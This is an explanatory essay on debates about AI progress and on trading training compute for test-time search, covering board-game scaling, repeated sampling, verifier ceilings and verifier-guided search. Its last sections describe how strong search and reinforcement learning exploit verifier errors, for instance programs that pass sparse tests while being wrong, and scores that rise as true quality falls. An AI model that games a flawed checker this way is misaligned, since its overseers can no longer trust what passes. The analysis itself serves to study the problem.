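LeCun has also made testable predictions. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions a little over a year later. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. The deadline is 2030, but in late 2026 the leading systems still have language models at their centre. LeCun has not changed his view, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world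 models.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that the missing part is symbolic reasoning, the manipulation of explicit rules and variables, as in algebra or an ordinary computer program. In March 2022 he published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Two years later he predicted that 2024 would bring several models at the level of GPT-4 but no massive advance and no robust cure for hallucination. This was a good forecast until late December, when OpenAI announced o3. Marcus then bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do as many as eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. He may still win, because the tasks include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

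With access to a programming environment, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize describes Astra's working notes as "compact symbolic world models". Such models are close to what LeCun and Marcus each said was missing. Marcus had already argued in July 2025 that models which write and run code prove him right, because the code is symbolic.

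He was right that symbols help, and a small experiment by Nicky Case and Nora Danger supports him. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, they built a purely symbolic program that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, and it did even better when combined with a neural network. But if the wall was supposed to stop neural networks from using symbols themselves, it did not exist. LeCun's position is harder to judge from grid games, whose rules are exact and never change, because he is mainly interested in the physical world, where no short program captures everything that matters.

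### Sutskever and Patel: generalisation and learning on the job

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this era, which he dated from 2020, was giving way to another "age of research", this time with big computers. He said the main problem was that models generalise dramatically worse than people. A model can excel at competitive programming after practising an enormous number of problems and still lack the judgement of a student who practised for a hundred hours. Sutskever expected the existing approach to improve somewhat further and then stall, even while it earned companies huge revenues. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

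A year later, these tests do not show a stall. This counts somewhat against the forecast but not against most of the diagnosis, since Sutskever never denied that companies could keep improving their models with enough practice material. The longer forecast still has between 4 and 19 years left.

Patel set out a related view a few weeks later in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

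Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist who had been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher at the table replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, which was that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

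There are two good replies. The first, which Patel considers himself, is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again for every customer. He accepts this for browsers but says that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. The second, from a reader's comment on the essay, is that a large group of AI agents might learn quickly even if each agent learns slowly, because they could notice which skill they lack, build the training environment themselves and update the shared model. Such a group might need a thousand times more data than a person and still learn sooner, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. The reader conceded that this would not work for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. The reply works where agents can easily make many attempts and check the results.

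Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 weakens Patel's case but doesn't settle the matter. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed. However, although ARC Prize keeps the test games hidden, a company can still train on similar ones. The games are also short, whereas an employee has to retain what they learn for months, and knowledge in a model's working notes is not yet part of the model.

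Most of Patel's dated predictions are still open. He expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought AI would take another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as people do. He also expected revenues to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without all knowledge work being automated, and AGI to arrive "in the next decade or two". In November 2026 he sharply shortened his forecast, and he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

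Patel also defended critics who raise the bar after each success. He wrote that if he had been shown Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, so his idea of what the work required must have been too narrow. This is reasonable, but it makes sceptics very hard to refute unless they name the next test in advance, as ARC Prize has done. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not call Astra AGI now, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

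### The scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord's objection starts from the scaling laws themselves. In January 2025 he pointed out that the graphs that inspired the rush to scale show very poor returns. In OpenAI's original law of 2020, the loss L falls with training compute C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

To halve the loss, a developer must therefore multiply compute by 2^20, or about a million. The curves look encouraging because both axes are logarithmic. Ord added that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result without changing the shape of the curve.

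Ord's argument implies that steady improvement along a fixed curve needs steeply rising budgets, but he did not predict that progress would stop. AI still improved impressively. Ord explains this paradox by saying that there was plenty of room to spend more, and that a small improvement in loss might be worth a great deal of money.

In the two o3 results, using 172 times the compute only about halved the share of failed puzzles, from 24.3% to 12.5%. But new methods and new models then improved performance faster than anyone could have by spending more on o3. ARC-AGI-1 scores are now at 98.5%, and on ARC-AGI-3 Astra's best result cost less than its weaker results in the standard harness. These results support Ord's view of the returns to brute force but give little support to a forecast of slow progress.

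### The scalers' reply

Defenders of scaling reply that reasoning, tools and reinforcement learning were all added to large pretrained models, and worked because those models were large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Defenders who argue this way give up pure scaling in the strict sense, since the methods changed a good deal, but they still hold that scale was necessary.

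The ARC results offer some support for the view that larger models are more capable. Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model in Anthropic's range, scores 89% on the original puzzles but only 2.8% on the interactive games, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.7%. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes and the harnesses may differ. However, the competition winners reached high scores with far less hardware, and a model of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. Those systems were built for one kind of puzzle, while the large models also do well on many other tasks. Small, well-designed systems seem to be enough for a narrow task, but nobody has yet shown that they can handle a broad range of tasks.

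Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who championed scaling early, argues in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* that search and compute are not rivals. Branwen describes intelligence as a search over possible programs, and more compute makes it possible to search through more and longer ones. Branwen once thought that good algorithms required deep insight and couldn't be obtained by buying computers. GPT-3 was the crucial test. If scaling had been bogus, such a large increase in size should have produced an unimpressive model, but GPT-3 was impressive.

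Branwen also recalls forecasts that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, made by extending trends in computing power. Legg expected a first generalist system around 2019, agents with roughly human abilities around 2025, and AGI by 2030. These descriptions are loose enough to argue about, but the timing of the first two looks more accurate than most of the sceptics' predictions.

Knoop's remaining claim is that ideas are scarcer than compute. Branwen answers that research papers present results as the product of insight and leave out the trial and error. The developers of DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, found that they could remove more and more of the program's tree search and get better models, but only because they had enough compute to train many versions. If most new ideas come about this way, ideas are scarce partly because researchers lack the compute to try them.

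## How much training can search replace?

Branwen's AlphaZero example suggests that training can replace some search. Search can also replace some training, since a weaker model that searches for longer can match a stronger one. Researchers have measured how much search it takes to make up for a given amount of training. They started with board games because the measurements are cleanest where a reliable verifier can identify good candidates.

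### Tree search in AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a neural network that takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The network does this without looking ahead.

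Monte Carlo tree search adds the looking ahead. The program builds a tree of positions that could follow from the current one, in many short passes. On each pass it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

Q + U, where U ∝ P/(1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier passes reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates Q for every move along the way. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another 10%. If the constant in U is 1, their bonuses start at 0.6 and 0.1. After nine passes through the first move, its bonus is 0.06, so the search tries the second move unless the first has a high enough Q to make up the difference. When the search ends, the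 program favours the move it has tried most often.

On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds to search before each move. Without search, the network played the move it rated most probable, and its rating was 3,055. It would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Yet two years of better methods and training had made the network alone almost as strong as the complete 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had a rating of 3,144 and used search on 176 graphics chips.

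The network got this strong by learning from the search. The search usually finds better moves than the network's own first guesses. So after each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p

Here v is the network's value for a position, z is the result of the game, p is the network's move probabilities, and π is the improved probabilities from the search. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large parameters.) The better network then guides a better search, which supplies better targets for the next round. The rules of Go determine z, which ties the process to real wins and losses. AlphaGo Zero repeated this cycle over 29 million games in 40 days, and DeepMind's AlphaZero later applied the same method to chess and shogi.

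### The exchange rate in Hex

AlphaGo Zero's ratings show that search helped a great deal, but not how much extra training would have had the same effect. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones measured this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played the snapshots against one another. Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

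Jones then varied the size of the search on the 9×9 board from 1 position to 512. Ten times as much training compute reduced the test-time compute needed for a given strength of play by a factor of about 15. More training cannot shrink the search below one position, and for any one network, strength follows an S-shaped curve as the search grows, so longer searches eventually stop helping.

This rate compares multiples of compute rather than absolute amounts, and multiplying one move's search by 15 uses far less compute than multiplying a whole training run by ten. According to Jones, this is because a search only has to improve play in one position, whereas training has to improve it across all the positions that might come up.

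### Repeated attempts by language models

For a language model, the simplest search is to make many independent attempts at a problem. Brown and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software projects whose own tests can check the fixes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Search could also be cheaper. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

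Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the number of attempts, on a logarithmic scale. Models from the same family produced curves of similar shape, shifted sideways, so a better model was worth a roughly constant multiple of attempts, much as in Hex. Whether that multiple justified the extra computation per attempt depended on the task. For the same total computation, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had higher coverage than the 70-billion version on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

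Where no automatic check was available, choosing a right answer proved much harder than producing one. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to choose among the attempts by majority vote and by using another model's scores, but their best results rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% with the same hundredfold increase in attempts. The coverage figures may also overstate the models' ability, because they count any attempt with the right final answer. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts, and some of that was probably lucky guessing.

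Later experiments narrowed the gap by using more compute for checking. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro make 200 attempts at each of 15 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Taking a majority vote solved 4 problems, while having the model check each of its own attempts repeatedly solved 8. On one problem, 124 attempts gave the same wrong answer and only one gave the right answer, but the model still selected the right one by checking.

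Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, compared spending compute on finding candidate answers with spending it on checking them, using questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 calls to its search tools to find a candidate answer and 18 to check one. Its accuracy started at 35.7%. About 560 more calls spent on finding candidates raised it to 40.8%, while about 100 calls spent on checking raised it to 45%. On tasks like these, a developer who puts all the extra compute into more candidates wastes much of it.

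### A small model that searches against a larger one

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer should train a larger model or let a smaller one search. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra compute to revise its answers or search for good ones, and compared it on the MATH benchmark with a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once.

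To make the comparison fair, both options had to use the same total compute. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. If the developer keeps the small model, the savings on training can pay for search. Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token and running the model takes 2, so the small model can use

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal compute on every question. R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number in its pretraining. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the small model can use about 258 times its normal compute. With R = 22, it can use only about 16 times as much, because the savings are spread over far more questions.

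The small model generally did better on easy questions and when R was low, while the larger one did better on hard questions and when R was high. More search helped very little on the hardest questions. Poor checking may be part of the reason, since Snell and colleagues used a trained model as the verifier. They also didn't count the compute used to estimate each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question.

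*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters and a well-chosen search method beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. But these problems were no longer hard by then. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 426 of 500 MATH problems right at the first attempt. The best search method also depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports a similar result, based on more than 30 billion tokens generated with eight open models. No method was best in every case, although the best result from any method kept improving as test-time compute increased.

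### Measurements from 2026

The scores in these early experiments are now history, and current models do much of their searching inside a single long chain of thought. The exchange rate seems to have changed less. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but the token counts do not support this.)

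The match with Jones's figure of 15 is partly luck. A token from a smaller model takes less computation, so the ratio would be lower if it were measured in operations rather than tokens. The models also differed in age and training methods, and some of the apparent benefit of training compute may come from better methods. The rate also varies by task. OpenAI released two open models together, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger one gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, another of the benchmarks.

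Test-time compute may replace reinforcement learning at a different rate than it replaces pretraining. OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, show that 100 times more test-time compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates from the same charts that reinforcement learning would have needed 10,000 times more compute for the same gain. Epoch AI warns against relying on this estimate in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis.

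*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested up to 12 leading models with much larger inference budgets than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they learned whether each one was correct. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the usual maximum to a much higher limit.

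| Benchmark | Subject | Tokens per attempt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual token budget was already large, so the small gain there mostly means that the models had already got what they could from extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. This supports the view that training and search are complementary, because better models gained more from additional search. It also affects how to interpret Snell and colleagues' result on hard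 questions. Whether a question is too hard for search depends on the model, and later models can use search to solve some questions that earlier ones could not.

Even where more search helps, each further gain takes many more tokens than the last. In cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. At that rate, if gaining ten points takes ten times the original budget, gaining twenty takes a hundred times the original budget.

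Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared AI agents with simply starting again. Suppose one player makes n independent attempts at a task and keeps the best, while another makes m attempts with the same model. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale, this is a lead of

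400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Ten times as many attempts therefore add 400 points, whatever the task. Liu and colleagues gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems with automatic scoring, such as making code run faster. At first, several agents gained more than 400 points for a tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all of them were gaining less, and starting afresh would have used the tokens better. On one packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

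In programming contests that ran for days, the best human contestants kept improving and overtook agents that had levelled off within a day. The agents used models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models may keep improving for longer.

Heavy use of test-time compute does not always mean that returns are falling. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task needs more tokens, just as a person would need more hours for it. An agent that uses 50 times more tokens to do 50 times more work is just as efficient as before, but returns fall when the extra tokens go into a task of the same size.

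### When search pays

*From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that search helps most when a model is competent at a task but hasn't mastered it. This fits the formula for repeated attempts. A model that is too weak mostly repeats its failures, while one that already succeeds nine times in ten can gain at most ten percentage points.

Search can replace training only over a limited range. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that this range is often a few orders of magnitude. Beyond it, a developer needs a better generator. But a good verifier can extend the range a long way. Brown and colleagues note that AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, was still improving at a million attempts per problem.

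### Ten times the training or ten times the search?

The better choice also depends on how many queries the model will answer, because the computation used in training is spread over all of them. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. If a typical answer is 10,000 tokens long, each query takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, so training takes as many operations as answering 3 billion queries.

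The developer could use ten times as much compute for training. Under the Chinchilla law, this would be enough to train a model about 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text, and each answer would then take 3.2 times as much compute. Or the developer could keep the original model and use ten times as much compute on every query. The table gives the total compute for training and use, in units of 10^24 operations.

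| Number of queries | Ten times the training | Ten times the compute per query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 6 |
| 4 billion | 85 | 86 |
| 100 billion | 692 | 2,006 |

For a thousand queries, the cost of the extra search is negligible. The two options cost the same at around 4 billion queries, and at 100 billion the extra search makes the total nearly three times as high. Capacity is also a problem at that scale. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that a company can run fewer copies of a model at once when each copy needs more compute.

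However, two systems that use the same total compute may not perform equally well. If it takes 14 times the tokens to match ten times the training, as in Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, the break-even point falls to about 2.5 billion queries. But a developer doesn't have to search equally hard on every query. If only one query in a hundred gets ten times the compute, average compute per query rises by 9%, and this approach uses less compute than the larger model however many queries there are. It is hard, though, to know which queries would benefit from more search.

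A developer with few queries to answer can increase the compute per query by much more than a factor of ten. Giving each of a thousand unsolved mathematics problems a million times the normal compute would take 2 × 10^24 operations, a third of the compute used in the original training run. If a search finds a proof, everyone can use it without repeating the search.

A developer can also train the model on what its searches find, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Those searches are then part of training, which is done once, and the improved model can answer later queries with less search.

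## What happens when the verifier is missing or wrong?

A good verifier can keep search useful for a million attempts, but few verifiers are perfect. Software tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and a model that checks answers may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote them. If the verifier accepts a wrong solution (a false positive), a system that keeps trying until something passes will stop there.

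### The ceiling on repeated attempts

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. On any attempt, the chance of a correct answer that passes is p, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is (1 − p)f. A rejected attempt changes neither figure, because the next attempt starts afresh. So whenever the verifier finally accepts an answer, that answer is correct with probability

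p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make the system more likely to have something to submit, but they don't make the submission more likely to be right.

If f is 0.05, an accepted answer is correct 95% of the time when p is 0.5, 69% of the time when p is 0.1, and only 17% of the time when p is 0.01. People turn to search when p is small, which is when an accepted answer is least likely to be correct. The table shows how much better the verifier has to be on harder problems.

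| Chance of success per attempt | Accepted answers that are correct, f = 5% | f = 0.5% | f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 17% | 67% |

If only a small share of a model's answers are correct, and a harder problem cuts that share by a factor of ten, the verifier's false positive rate must also fall by about a factor of ten to keep the accepted answers as reliable.

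Coverage does not reflect this. With p at 0.01, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer, but the roughly ten correct answers will be mixed with about fifty wrong ones that also pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives how quickly a system reaches the ceiling. If each attempt passes with probability s, whether right or wrong, the chance of submitting a correct answer after N attempts is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N. In this example s is about 0.06, so the chance is already 16% after 50 attempts and never exceeds 17%. Coverage is 39% after 50 attempts and keeps rising towards 100%.

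A sound proof checker has an f of zero, so it imposes no ceiling of this kind.

### How many attempts are worth making?

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few tests, and other researchers had since written much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough tests to determine which programs were correct. One problem, for example, was to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off their decimals, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

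Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For many of those models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of repeated sampling could match its accuracy. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests. The incorrect programs that passed were also worse in ways the tests did not measure, such as following instructions for naming variables.

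Stroebl and colleagues then supposed that attempts cost nothing but that accepting a wrong program does harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. If the harm was high enough, the best number was zero.

The risk that a passing program is wrong grows with each attempt, even though the attempts themselves don't get worse, because a rejection is evidence that the problem is hard. In the figures Stroebl and colleagues give for the model Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the problems are easy and the model solves them on 87% of attempts. The other 42% are hard and it solves them on 13%. The tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. The first attempt therefore produces a correct program that passes 56% of the time and a wrong program that passes 11% of the time. If the tests reject that attempt, the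 chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83%. On the second attempt, correct programs that pass outnumber wrong ones by only about 1.4 to 1, and on the third, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. Someone who loses as much from a wrong program as they gain from a correct one should stop after two attempts.

These numbers come from old models and sparse tests. Even in the same experiments, the risk rose much more slowly for the Code Llama models, so more attempts were worthwhile for them. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any generator whose verifier accepts some wrong answers.

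### Mistakes by stronger models pass more often

A better generator raises p, but that may not solve the problem, because f also depends on the generator. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rate almost always rose with ability. A weak model's wrong programs often fail on any input, whereas a strong model's may fail only on unusual ones.

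Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier study. The two results sound contradictory, but they can both be true because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of problems and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Then 88% of its accepted programs are correct. If a strong model solves 90% and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its accepted programs are correct. But on a problem that the strong model solves in 1% of attempts, only 3% of its accepted programs would be correct if its wrong programs still passed at the same rate. Tests that are good enough for today's model on today's problems may therefore be useless for a better model on harder problems.

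*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking in difficult mathematics, reports that models found errors more easily in answers by Claude Sonnet 4 than in answers by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a verifier, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to find the errors in the stronger models' answers.

When a verifier gives scores, some of the damage is easy to repair by changing the pass mark. Iyengar compared 19 reward models, models trained to score answers. At a fixed pass mark, 16 of them accepted a higher share of the wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. This repair isn't available for a test suite that only passes or fails a program, because there is no pass mark to adjust.

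### What even an imperfect verifier is worth

A developer can also do without a verifier by training a model to imitate worked solutions from people or a stronger model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach mathematically with training that uses a verifier. In the paper's setting, one developer has n expert solutions to imitate. The other has n attempts by the base model, each marked to show whether and how soon it reached the right answer, and uses them to train a verifier that then guides further training. The test-time budget, H, is the number of tokens the model can use on a problem. A solution earns one point for each token left in the budget when it reaches the right answer, so faster correct solutions score higher.

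The proof compares how far each method falls short of the best model that stays reasonably close to the base model. Any imitation method can fall short by at least the order of H/√n, where H is the budget and n is the amount of training data. The method with a verifier falls short by at most the order of H/n. Ignoring constants, the shortfalls are 100 points and 1 point when H and n are both 10,000, and 200 points and 1 point when both are 40,000. The advantage of having a verifier therefore grows as √H when training data grows in step with the budget.

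The result depends on two properties of the base model. First, its correct solutions to the same problem must vary widely in length, which makes it hard to learn from examples which methods are efficient. Second, it must have a reasonable chance of producing attempts clearly better than its own average, since otherwise the marks would not identify anything worth learning.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that imitation loses on every task. The guaranteed advantage also shrinks as a share of the maximum score as H increases, because the maximum is roughly H, which grows faster than √H.

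Setlur and colleagues compared methods with and without a verifier by training Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on the MATH competition problems. Without a verifier, they trained models to imitate sequences of wrong attempts that ended in a correct one. With a verifier, they sampled several answers and let a trained verifier choose. The method with a verifier used test-time compute about eight times as efficiently and training data about six times as efficiently. It also beat s1, a model trained to imitate a Google model's reasoning, when both used the same test-time compute. However, imitation did better on problems whose solutions varied little, partly because the verifier made mistakes.

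So a trained verifier with known errors was still much better than none on these problems. This is a strong argument for checking, but this kind of checking depends on a base model that can produce some good attempts.

### Using more compute to check

If checking errors limit accuracy, a developer can try to reduce them by checking each answer many times. Zhao and colleagues also tested this when they had Gemini 1.5 Pro verify its own answers, varying the number of attempts per problem up to 200 and the number of checks per attempt up to 50. Accuracy rose most when both increased together. Majority voting, which involves no checking, stopped improving. On AIME, it solved one fewer problem with 1,000 attempts than with 200, because it picks the most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

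Zhao and colleagues found that, among problems with at least one correct attempt, the model chose correctly more often as the number of attempts rose, even though there were more wrong answers to reject and the number of checks per attempt stayed the same. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer that is also clearly argued, which makes it easier to verify. They call this implicit scaling.

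This is consistent with the ceiling formula, which assumes that the system chooses at random among accepted answers. A system with a scoring verifier can instead choose the answer with the highest score, and Iyengar shows that its ceiling then depends on how many of the top-scoring answers are correct. On the AIME problem where only one attempt in 200 was right, that attempt scored 98% and the highest-scoring wrong answer scored 76%. With a pass mark of 50%, the verifier would have accepted up to 25 wrong attempts.

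Two techniques made the checks more accurate. One was to compare answers with each other, because errors are likely where answers disagree. The other was to have the model rewrite each answer as a formal-looking series of lemmas and proofs before looking for mistakes. Without such help, models were poor verifiers at the time. In a test of the hardest cases from these experiments, GPT-4o rejected 31% of the wrong answers, compared with 20% for guessing at the test's chosen rate.

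Checking the answers used far more compute than writing them. With 200 attempts, 50 checks each and about 13,000 tokens per check, one AIME problem took 130 million tokens, or about $650 at the prices of the time. Discarding weak attempts early cut this to about $200, and using a smaller model for the checks cut it to $12, though the system then solved seven problems instead of eight. In this experiment, then, verification was limited largely by compute. But even the more expensive checks were imperfect, since the 200 attempts included a correct answer for 11 of the 15 problems and the system selected it for only eight.

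### When guidance makes search worse

A verifier can also guide the search while the model is still working on an answer. Yu, Li and Wang (*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. At each step of a solution, the model wrote several possible continuations, a trained verifier scored them, and the search kept only the highest-scoring ones. The researchers compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, between the surviving solutions and the same number of independent attempts.

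With a single surviving solution, guided search did much better than independent attempts, in one case by more than 20 percentage points. As the number of solutions grew, independent attempts caught up and then overtook guided search. On the MATH problems, one type of guided search fell behind once there were four solutions and was about 20 points behind with 32.

The reversal was worst on the problems where guidance should have been most useful. On the hardest level of MATH, the same type of search went from 7 points ahead with one solution to 24 points behind with 32 solutions. When the training problems included none from that level, it went from 1 point ahead to 33 behind. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had produced a promising partial solution at every step but at some point discarded them all.

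Yu et al. and Zhao et al. reached opposite conclusions partly because they used verifiers differently. Wrongly rejecting a finished answer loses only that answer, but wrongly rejecting a half-written solution loses every answer it could have led to. Because similar solutions get similar scores, a verifier may reject all the partial solutions that lead to the correct answer at once. Independent attempts keep solutions that the verifier would have scored poorly. But comparing methods by coverage, the share of problems where at least one attempt is correct, favors independent attempts and does not show that a user without a perfect verifier would get better answers from them.

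### Why strong optimisation finds a verifier's errors

A verifier's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers therefore favors both better answers and errors that raise the score. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winning answer's lead in score over a typical answer comes from error. More search still helps in this case, but quality rises only half as much as the score.

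Results can get worse if the verifier's large errors are more common than great answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but contains something that makes the verifier score it above any good answer. Among ten attempts, there is a 0.1% chance that such an answer appears. Among 100,000 attempts, one is almost certain to appear and be selected. This can happen without any intention to deceive the verifier, because a search large enough to find one-in-10,000 successes is also large enough to find errors that are equally rare.

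Training against the verifier also makes false positives more common, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the verifier accepts. Repeated sampling doesn't have this effect, since it leaves the generator unchanged. An error that was rare at the start of training can become common by the end, while the scores go up throughout. Setlur and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in a small artificial task. As the test-time budget grew, their trained verifier became less accurate and the model trained on its scores began to fall behind. One remedy was to collect more training data for the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues also point to earlier research on reward models, in which optimising the score too hard made true performance worse.

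A system can limit the damage by trusting the verifier less. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), the weight of each answer is

P × V^α

where P is the generator's probability for the answer, V is the verifier's score, and α sets how much the score counts. If the verifier overrates an answer by 10%, the answer's weight rises by 10% when α is 1, but by a factor of 2.6 when α is 10. Raising α therefore helps only as long as the verifier is informative enough to make up for the larger errors.

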